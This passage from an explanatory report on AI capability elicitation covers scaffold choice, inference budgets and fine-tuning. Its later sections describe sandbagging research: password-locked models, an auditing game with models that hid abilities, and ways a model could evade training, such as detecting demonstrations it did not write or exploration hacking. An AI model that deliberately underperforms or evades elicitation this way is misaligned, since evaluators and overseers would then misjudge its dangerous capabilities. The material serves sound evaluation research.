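Results on bug fixing mostly support this. Hu and colleagues note that on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the OpenHands scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own tests on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped some of the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest (34.3% against 33.7%).

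On ProgramBench the pattern reversed, and only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must be fairly capable before it can use a complex scaffold. They also suggest that developers may have trained their models heavily on fault repair, which would make a scaffold less necessary for those tasks. If so, the gap on SWE-bench is shrinking as much because the tasks are familiar to the models as because the models have become more capable in general.

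Starace predicted before the GAIA experiment that the strongest models would show the smallest gaps. Within the Claude family, this held on Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace suggests that harder tasks may leave more of a strong model's ability unused when the scaffold is poor, or that Opus may have had little room to improve on Level 1, where it already scored 83% with ReAct. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

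The gap between the best and worst scaffolds also combines gains from some scaffolds with losses from others. Much of Haiku's Level 2 gap exists because it scored lower with the planner-then-executor scaffold than with ReAct. The improvement over ReAct, which matters more for elicitation, was 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. The stronger models in this family therefore gained more, but only when the runs with the interface fault are left out. If those runs count as failures, the improvements are 11, 10 and 14 points, which is close to no trend.

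Results from the other two companies' models weaken the case for any general rule. GPT-5.5 had the highest ReAct score on Level 2 and gained only 6 points from the best alternative scaffold, as the original prediction suggests, while Gemini gained 17. The GAIA results count against the claim that scaffold effects reliably shrink as models improve, but they are too few and too mixed to establish that the effects grow.

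The scoring rule can also affect whether stronger models appear less sensitive to the scaffold. Across the models in *Harness-Bench*, when a score of 0.8 counted as success, the correlation between a model's average score and how much its results varied by scaffold was −0.73, so stronger models tended to vary less. When only full credit counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is close to none.

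Results on ARC-AGI-3 are similarly ambiguous. Better memory handling raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 37, so the stronger model gained more points. But Sol's score almost tripled, while Astra's rose by 60%. The two results also come from different sets of games, which makes them harder to compare.

Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds will probably stay important or become more so, though future models might build whatever tools they need and make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. They say their data can't show how scaffolds have improved over time.

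A tester therefore needs to take this step even when a model is strong. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which takes little effort compared with the harm a wrong conclusion could do. The comparison is most informative if the scaffolds differ in both structure and memory handling, and if the tester repeats both runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. For the 40 software tasks, the tester might compare a plain loop with a planner and rater that keep the model's earlier reasoning. If the loop solves five tasks, a score of six with the alternative could be due to chance, but a score of 18 would mean that the first score mostly reflected the limits of the loop.

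## Raising the inference budget

Even with a good prompt and scaffold, a model fails if the run stops before the model has finished. In the software example, a model that needs 600,000 tokens to find a flaw will always fail at the 200,000-token limit and score the same as a model that could never find one.

Agents use up tokens quickly because most scaffolds resend the whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth, or about 10 million over all 100 steps. A budget of 200,000 tokens would end that run after 13 steps.

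Testers may also limit the time, the cost or the number of turns (a turn is one action by the model and the result it gets back). The run ends when the model reaches any of these limits. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro have allowed between 50 and 250 turns. TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, has time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. Under a time limit, a slow connection to the model can cause a failure unrelated to ability.

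Two token budgets of the same size can also allow different amounts of work if tokens are counted differently. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 10 hours and 5 million tokens per run, but it counted each output token as two new input tokens and each cached input token (repeated text that takes less compute to process) as a tenth of a new input token. An agent that reads 4 million cached tokens and 500,000 new ones, and writes 100,000, uses 4.6 million tokens by a plain count but 1.1 million by the weighted count.

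UK AISI checked 61 published sources of benchmark scores and found that 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit.

### Ways to spend more compute

The simplest way to raise the inference budget is to let a single run continue for longer, so that the agent can explore, notice a mistake and try something else. A very long run also depends on compaction, in which the scaffold summarises older messages.

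Testers can also let the model submit more than one answer. After each submission, the scaffold prompts the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. This prompt may be the same neutral message every time, or it may state whether the answer was correct, which researchers call oracle feedback.

These methods are serial, because each step builds on the one before. In parallel attempts, the model starts the task from scratch several times, and testers usually count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Starting over keeps the model from being stuck with a bad idea from an earlier attempt, but it also loses anything useful it found there. If ten attempts share a budget of 10 million tokens, each gets 1 million, and all ten may end before the model can solve the task.

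### Drawing a curve of score against tokens

To see how much the budget matters, testers can set a high cap and record how many tokens each run had used when it first produced a correct answer. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget. Suppose three of five runs succeed, after 300,000, 900,000 and 4 million tokens. The score is 20% at a budget of 500,000, 40% at 1 million and 60% at 5 million. Testers usually plot budgets on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the budget by the same amount.

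One set of long runs therefore gives the whole curve. This assumes the model would have worked the same way under a lower cap. An agent that can see its remaining tokens, as in *Agent in a Bottle*, might work faster when it has fewer, so the curve could underestimate its score in a real run with a small budget.

A curve drawn this way cannot fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens.

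### What UK AISI found on seven benchmarks

In mid-2026, UK AISI reported tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, summarised in *More compute, more capability*. Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 took the five main benchmarks. Each model made five runs per task without feedback and five with it. All the runs used the same ReAct-style scaffold, which summarised old context. For the other two benchmarks, both on cybersecurity, UK AISI reused results from earlier tests with five runs per task.

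UK AISI's caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens. For each main benchmark, it compared the score at its cap with the score at the budget published tests typically use. Where those tests limited turns or time, it estimated the equivalent number of tokens from its own runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | UK AISI's cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
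| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

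The ± figures show how much the gain varied between models, apparently as one standard deviation, and are not margins of error for the average. With six models, a standard deviation of 11.0 would give the FrontierMath average a standard error of about 4.5 points. The average gain is a poor guide to any single model's gain when the spread is almost as large. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so solving one more in every run would raise a model's score by 8.3 points.

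The gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by different amounts. The FrontierMath budget rose tenfold, while the TerminalBench budget rose by only 37%. If gains scale with the logarithm of the budget, TerminalBench's 1.3-point gain is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase, not far below the FrontierMath gain. On HealthBench, using more than 600 times the typical budget added almost nothing to the score.

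The gain from a larger budget also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The small gains in the table are consistent with this, because they start from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. A tester who gave the model 1 million tokens on TerminalBench would have underestimated its score by much more than 1.3 points.

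Feedback increased the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points, but on FrontierMath only from 11.4 to 11.9.

The first cybersecurity benchmark consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens. All ten models that took it were still improving at the cap. The second, The Last Ones, is a single long exercise in a simulated company network, with a cap of up to 100 million tokens and a score for partial progress. Three of the five models were still improving at the cap. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further, and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the exercise.

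UK AISI had seen a similar pattern in March 2026, when it and the security company Irregular each tested models on some of their own private tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that older models gained less from large budgets, while models from November 2025 kept improving. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. The tests included too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and UK AISI could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

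In those tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many tokens as the last. A single run at the 50-million-token cap still cost only about $10 on average, and always less than $60. Such a test becomes expensive when many tasks are each run several times.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It usually falls at first, because a very small budget produces few successes, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that fail anyway. The score may keep rising past the budget where the cost per success is lowest. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each at a small budget and ten succeed, while at a larger budget they cost $8 each and 40 succeed. The cost per success doubles from $10 to $20, but a tester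 who stopped at the small budget would miss 30 successes. The choice of budget for an inability claim therefore also depends on what the relevant actor could spend (see the section on deciding when the effort has been enough).

### Measuring whether the curve has levelled off

UK AISI measures growth at the end of the curve with this formula:

growth at the cap = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] ÷ log₁₀(2)

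On a logarithmic scale, one doubling of the inference budget covers about 30% of a tenfold increase (log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.301). Dividing the gain from the last doubling by 0.301 therefore converts it into points per tenfold increase. UK AISI counts anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak growth, or a plateau.

Suppose a model scores 40.5% at 5 million tokens and 42% at 10 million. That 1.5-point gain from doubling the budget equals about 5 points per tenfold increase (1.5 ÷ log₁₀ 2), so the curve is still rising. The threshold of 1 point per tenfold increase corresponds to a gain of only about 0.3 points in the last doubling.

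That is a strict standard for a plateau, and a few late successes can decide whether a curve meets it. Each model had 860 runs on TerminalBench with both feedback conditions combined, so three successes in the second half of the budget would add 0.35 points and put the curve above the threshold. On FrontierMath, with 120 runs, one late success would add 0.83 points, or 2.8 points per tenfold increase in budget. A cumulative curve cannot fall, but luck can make it look as if it is still rising.

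The formula can also reveal growth that looks small on an ordinary scale. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that tried to raise other models' benchmark scores by training them. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. By UK AISI's measure, that is still about 7 points per tenfold increase in tokens. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the second half added 9.8 points, or about 33 per tenfold increase. Returns diminished on both benchmarks, but neither curve had plateaued in UK AISI's sense.

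The benefit of a larger budget varied by benchmark. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, but they levelled off on HealthBench within the typical budget of 16,000. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off between the typical budget of 64,000 tokens and the cap. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

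### Newer models and larger budgets

UK AISI found that newer models generally gained more from extra compute. It compared models' release dates with how steeply their scores rose once they had begun to solve tasks. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On the other three benchmarks it was between −0.07 and 0.20, so the pattern depends on the type of task. The main benchmarks also had only six models each.

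Most of the improvement came from newer models solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. UK AISI counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, so that one lucky success was not enough. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks it analysed this way, and were more reliable on all except HealthBench. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks for the tasks they solved. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

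A budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's. AISI estimated models' time horizons on cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the most capable recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

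Agents run out of budget first on longer tasks. Across 78 of UK AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person takes to do it. The fitted exponents were between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Testers who know that a task takes an expert a day can use this relationship to check whether their budget is at all realistic. But the relationship varies considerably between tasks and has so far been tested only in these two fields.

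### Repeated answers and parallel attempts

UK AISI also measured the benefit of allowing several submissions and of splitting a fixed number of tokens among ten shorter runs. The total budget is the same in the last two columns of this table.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback (points) | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback (points) | Solved in one long run | Solved in any of ten short runs |
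|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The submission rule can affect scores much more than the token limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the token limit from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points, while allowing more submissions added about 14, nearly all within three or four attempts. Most published tests that state a submission limit allow only one. Testers who kept that limit and doubled the token budget might wrongly conclude that extra compute could not help.

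Feedback significantly improved the chance of eventual success on only two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, it seemed to help models decide sooner when to change approach. They achieved 90% of the gain from resubmitting within five submissions with feedback, but needed up to 14 without it.

Parallel attempts help only if each one gets enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens, while on SWE-Bench Pro they did so only at a total budget between 23 million and 30 million tokens. Newer models gained less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs of 1 million tokens than with one run of 10 million.

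### Why a flat curve does not prove inability

A curve may be flat because the runs ended before they reached the token limit. UK AISI used a language model to stop runs in which the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of unsolved runs ended this way, with tokens left over. A higher token limit would have made no difference to those runs, though a different prompt or scaffold might have. On TerminalBench, more than a third of unsolved runs used up the budget. Testers should record why each run ended before they interpret the curve.

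Limits other than the token budget can also flatten the curve of score against budget. If a scaffold stops after 50 turns, raising the budget from 2 million to 20 million tokens may not change the score. The curve will also flatten if the model fills its context window and the scaffold has no way to summarise the history.

A score that stays at zero is especially hard to interpret. No model that UK AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only full completions and capped the budget at 10 million tokens would have measured 0% at both 5 million and 10 million, and the formula would have given zero growth. Partial credit helps because it can show that a model is getting further into a task as the budget rises, even before it can finish.

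The agent may also lack information that more thinking cannot supply. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) gave six models extra computation or extra information at points where agents had become stuck. On a scale from 0 to 1, extra computation improved the result by 0.13 for the weakest model, but by about 0.01 for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gains that could have been due to chance. In the 24 situations that all six models handled badly, extra information improved every model's result by 0.12 to 0.25.

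This seems to conflict with UK AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets. A possible explanation is that an agent working on a long cyber or programming task can use its tokens to collect information, for example by running a program and reading the error message. UK AISI likewise suggests that compute helps most where agents can check their own work, and less where feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable.

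An agent may also use extra tokens to improve a bad plan. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, agents on harder tasks used additional compute to refine their original strategy but did not find a better one. In such cases, changing the scaffold or making several fresh attempts would test ability better than raising the budget again.

A flat curve can depend heavily on how testers use the inference budget. HealthBench scores barely changed with longer runs but rose by 28 points when testers took the best of ten shorter ones. UK AISI says the flat curve for longer runs could reflect missing medical knowledge, an insensitive grader, an unsuitable scaffold or some combination of these.

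A flat curve is stronger evidence that a small budget doesn't explain a low score if the runs had room to continue and the model could check its work. METR's preliminary test with four times the token budget, described in the previous section, left Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon almost unchanged. UK AISI cites METR's results as a sign that the continued gains from larger budgets on cyber tasks may not extend to all software engineering.

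### Why a high score can overstate practical use

Oracle feedback gives the model information that a user might not have. Someone asking an unsolved medical or academic question can't tell the model that its first 11 answers were wrong. Similar feedback is available in normal use for a program that must pass a set of tests, a mathematical proof that software can check, or a capture-the-flag task, where success is obvious. Testers can therefore include feedback when the actor described in the inability claim would have it, but should also report a score without it.

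Counting the best of many answers causes a similar problem, because a user who can't tell which answer is correct may choose a wrong one. When UK AISI counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct repair once they had found it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

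More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. UK AISI checked for such mistakes on Humanity's Last Exam by using two stronger models as graders. The original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so false passes can't explain the large gain from ten attempts. It had also rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, which suggests that the reported scores were slightly too low.

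The HealthBench grader was much noisier. On answers where the two stronger graders roughly agreed, its score was at least 0.2 too high about 17% of the time, and too low about as often. UK AISI argues that such errors cancel out on average, but taking the best of ten scores tends to pick ones that are too high, so grading errors probably account for some of HealthBench's 28-point gain.

A test that overestimates a model's ability can still help show that the model can't do a task, because a model that fails even with correctness feedback and ten attempts will probably fail without them. If it succeeds only under those conditions, the testers have found an ability that only some actors could use.

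### When more reasoning lowers the score

More compute can also make a model's final answer worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to look for this effect. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then reads irrelevant statements about probabilities. It must say how many fruits there are, and the answer is always two.

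The researchers either requested a particular level of reasoning, from none to many thousands of tokens, or left the level unset, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Claude Opus 4 answered almost every fruit question correctly with little reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When the level was unset and the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. It did not fall this way when the researchers set the level.

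Results from tests where researchers requested a given amount of reasoning are better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors. When a model chooses how long to reason, it may write more because it is already having trouble with the problem. On logic puzzles, all the models did worse when they chose to write longer answers, but results were mixed when the researchers requested more reasoning.

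In another task, models predicted students' grades from details such as sleep, stress and hours of study. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on weaker ones. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. The failure came partly from the prompt, so a tester could have mistaken it for a limit of the model.

Longer reasoning often does not lower accuracy. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic sets, including MultiArith and GSM8K. OpenAI's o3 improved on the counting task with more reasoning when the distractions were Python code and the researchers set the reasoning level.

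Other researchers have found that longer reasoning can also lower accuracy on more ordinary benchmarks. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured how accurate six models' answers would have been if the models had stopped reasoning earlier. Averaged over four groups of benchmarks, accuracy fell 5.6 to 13.4 points from its peak, depending on the model. Some of this drop may arise because the peak is chosen afterwards from noisy measurements. A tester also would not know in advance where to stop. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that models begin to overthink at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

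*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that is merely wasteful from reasoning that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Only the second kind lowers a score, and a cumulative curve does not show it because the earlier correct answer still counts. Testers can detect it by also plotting the accuracy of the final answer at each level of reasoning. If accuracy peaks at an intermediate level, testing only at the highest level would underestimate the model. Testers can choose the best level on the development set, as they would choose a prompt or scaffold, and then use it on the test set.

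## Fine-tuning, and testing the method on hidden abilities

Unlike a new prompt, scaffold or token budget, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and it can bring out abilities that testers would miss by prompting alone. A tester who relies on prompts has to think of wording that works. With fine-tuning, the tester only has to supply or recognise good answers, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely.

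Prompts can also lower a score in unexpected ways. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. A tester could reword a task for weeks without discovering that a detail like this was the problem, but training on a few correct answers might remove the behavior.

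### What testers can train for

In 2024, METR measured how much GPT-4 had gained from general training in following instructions and acting as an agent. The 195 test tasks included programming puzzles, server repairs and questions the model could research on the web. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task.

| Model and scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's further training (June 2023 version), same scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
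| The same version with METR's additions | 38% ± 6 |

The base model had learned only to continue text. OpenAI's further training added 25 points, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own additions included better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. They added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could have been between about zero and 16 points.

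METR concluded tentatively that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and never used human demonstrations to train the model that proposed the actions. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 25-point gain may be an overestimate. These models date from 2023, and developers now train models much more heavily to act as agents, so the study is a poor guide to the size of either gain today.

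Testers can also use a "helpful only" version of the model, whose training may remove other kinds of underperformance as well as refusals. Redwood Research argues that this training works on habits that appear during it, such as a general reluctance to do harmful tasks. It would not remove underperformance limited to a few tasks that the training did not include.

The most direct option is to train the model on the kind of task in the test. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations, or good answers written by people or another model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted way to recover a hidden ability. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates the model's own attempts, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. This requires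 no demonstrations, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds on its own.

### An inability claim backed by training

In 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI used this kind of training to try to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because attackers would be able to retrain the released models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work.

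The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model not to refuse. They then used reinforcement learning to improve it in each field, gave it tools, and kept separate tasks for the final measurement.

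The trained versions scored below OpenAI's o3 overall, although they scored about the same as o3 on one outside group's biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach that threshold even with robust fine-tuning. This claim about what an actor could do with the model has much better support than a test of the released model could have given, though it depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly.

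The evidence is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity. Training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The cybersecurity gain was small enough to be due to chance. Wallace and colleagues report that the model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks and that most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. METR would classify some of these as spurious failures, so a better scaffold might have raised the score. The researchers tried several other methods, but none added more than four points. Every model, including o3, scored zero without hints on the hardest cybersecurity exercises, so those exercises could not show whether training had brought gpt-oss closer to success.

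Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills, and their scaffolds were simple. Their result also covers only the methods available in 2025.

### Hiding an ability to see whether testers can find it

Nobody knows the highest score that gpt-oss could reach, so the study cannot show how much its training missed. Researchers can check an elicitation method more directly with a planted-ability model, in which they have hidden an ability themselves. The usual procedure has three steps:

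1. Researchers train a capable model to do well only when the prompt contains a password, and to perform like a weaker model otherwise.
2. They measure its score with the password, which confirms that the ability is still there.
3. They apply the elicitation method without the password and measure how much of the ability returns.

The result can be expressed as a share of the hidden performance:

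share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) ÷ (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after fine-tuning, the method has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning this way on four main tasks: writing code, solving math problems, explaining faults in code, and answering MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Most of their models had about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. When the task required a long answer, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four.

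MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information, and a model can easily memorise it. A full written solution contains much more information about how to do the task.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the trained models did better than Llama but often scored far below their scores with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. They note that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation that fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. In the fault-explanation task, models trained on good reference answers still scored far below their scores with the password. The gap nearly disappeared when the demonstrations came from a version of the same model trained for the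 task, probably because the model could imitate those more easily.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one method, researchers had the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and fault explanations when the model's first attempts were good enough, but worked much less well on mathematics, where the attempts were very poor. If 5% of attempts succeed, 640 attempts give about 32 correct answers to learn from, but if only one in 10,000 succeeds, the chance of getting even one is about 6%. Training the model on a few medium-quality demonstrations first often helped. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on a smaller model's answers fully recovered a hidden coding ability that reinforcement learning had failed to recover.

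Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change a model's weights. They used ordinary password-locked models and a new kind they had designed to be harder to elicit. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the harder kind, so a tester who had tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models couldn't do it. Combining methods also seemed to help.

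### The auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test more realistic by not telling the testers which models were hiding abilities. One team prepared five models. Two hid abilities, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

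The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train anything. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Prompting had misled them. Besides worked examples, they tried 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, which they did not expect to help an honest model. Some of the honest models still improved, two of them more than Cedar. Different models also responded to different prompts, so they could not reliably use a trusted model to judge how much improvement was normal.

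The auditors then had 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. For each evaluation, they trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with the password, and the auditors correctly identified it as sandbagging. They ran out of time before they could train Oak on a capture-the-flag task, and still classified only two of the five models correctly. After the game, the researchers recovered Oak's hidden ability too by training it on one demonstration.

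Training on something other than the tested task worked much less well. Cedar improved on most tasks after a demonstration of a different one, but Oak's capture-the-flag score did not rise after training on reasoning or programming. Training the models not to refuse brought refusals close to zero but did not improve their scores, and it lowered those scores on most tasks. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies had more success with this method, often because they trained on questions closer to those in the test.

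The experiments give testers good reason to train the model on correct demonstrations of the tested task, even if they can write or obtain only one. The results give much less support to a claim that the model can't do the task when that claim is based on prompting or on testing a version trained not to refuse.

### When training leaves an ability hidden

Redwood Research breaks the case for trusting this kind of fine-tuning into three premises:

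1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Training then removes the behaviour that it penalises.

**Underperformance may be absent from the training tasks.** Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set. The model would then not be trained on that task, and the developer would conclude from the low score that it lacks the ability. Oak is a small-scale example, since training on other tasks did not affect the one on which it was sandbagging.

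A model might also detect that it did not write the demonstrations. It could then imitate them well during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers in the test. Redwood suggests mixing human-written passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict when it is about to be trained on text it didn't write.

**The training signal may reward the wrong behaviour.** Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for copying its demonstrations, which lowers its score if the demonstrations are worse than its own best strategy. Redwood gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. An agent that learned to copy the humans would check less often, and might perform worse than if it had kept to a strategy that suited it. The results with Llama's demonstrations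 show that this problem can be large even when the hidden ability is well within what other models can do.

Paying for better demonstrations can help, because a person can spend a week on a task that a model does in five minutes. This stops working if people cannot do the task as well as the model, or cannot tell its best work from its second best. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own strategies, but it requires a reliable way to score attempts, and some tasks allow too many strategies to search. Taylor and colleagues add that models with a distinctive style of reasoning may lose some of their ability when trained on another model's answers.

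**Training may fail to remove the underperformance.** Redwood expects supervised fine-tuning to remove it in many cases, because "stop underperforming" is a simple change, like "stop refusing", which models learn from very few examples. But if the model underperforms on only one training task in 100, fixing that task would raise the average score by at most one point, so training may leave the behaviour in place. This matters if a single success would be dangerous.

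Under reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid its best strategies so consistently that it never produces a success to reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood thinks testers could often prevent this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does so. The problem is harder when the developer can't train an ability directly. For example, a model that learned to improve with practice over several days might also do so over a month, but the developer may have no workable way to train it on month-long tasks.

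These premises matter most when testers suspect deliberate underperformance, but they also apply to ordinary causes of low scores. If a model does badly because it formats its answers wrongly, training helps only if the model makes the same mistake on the training tasks and the scoring rule penalises it.

### Teaching an ability instead of revealing it

Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite error, when a model learns something new from the training and testers conclude that it could do the task all along. For example, in one of the auditing game's evaluations, the models played noughts and crosses against a program that always made the same replies. After training on one demonstration game, most of them scored close to 100% because they could copy its moves, so their scores were very little evidence of how well they could play.

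Scores in other evaluations also rose by more than the hidden ability could explain:

| Model and task | Points hidden by the password | Points gained from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Oak (sandbagging), capture-the-flag exercises | 13 | about 35 |
| Baobab (honest), difficult science questions | none | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (honest, used for comparison), reasoning questions | none | 10 |

The auditors remained convinced that Baobab was sandbagging because its performance improved. Part of such a gain may also be luck, since the auditors chose the stage of training where the model scored highest on the evaluation itself.

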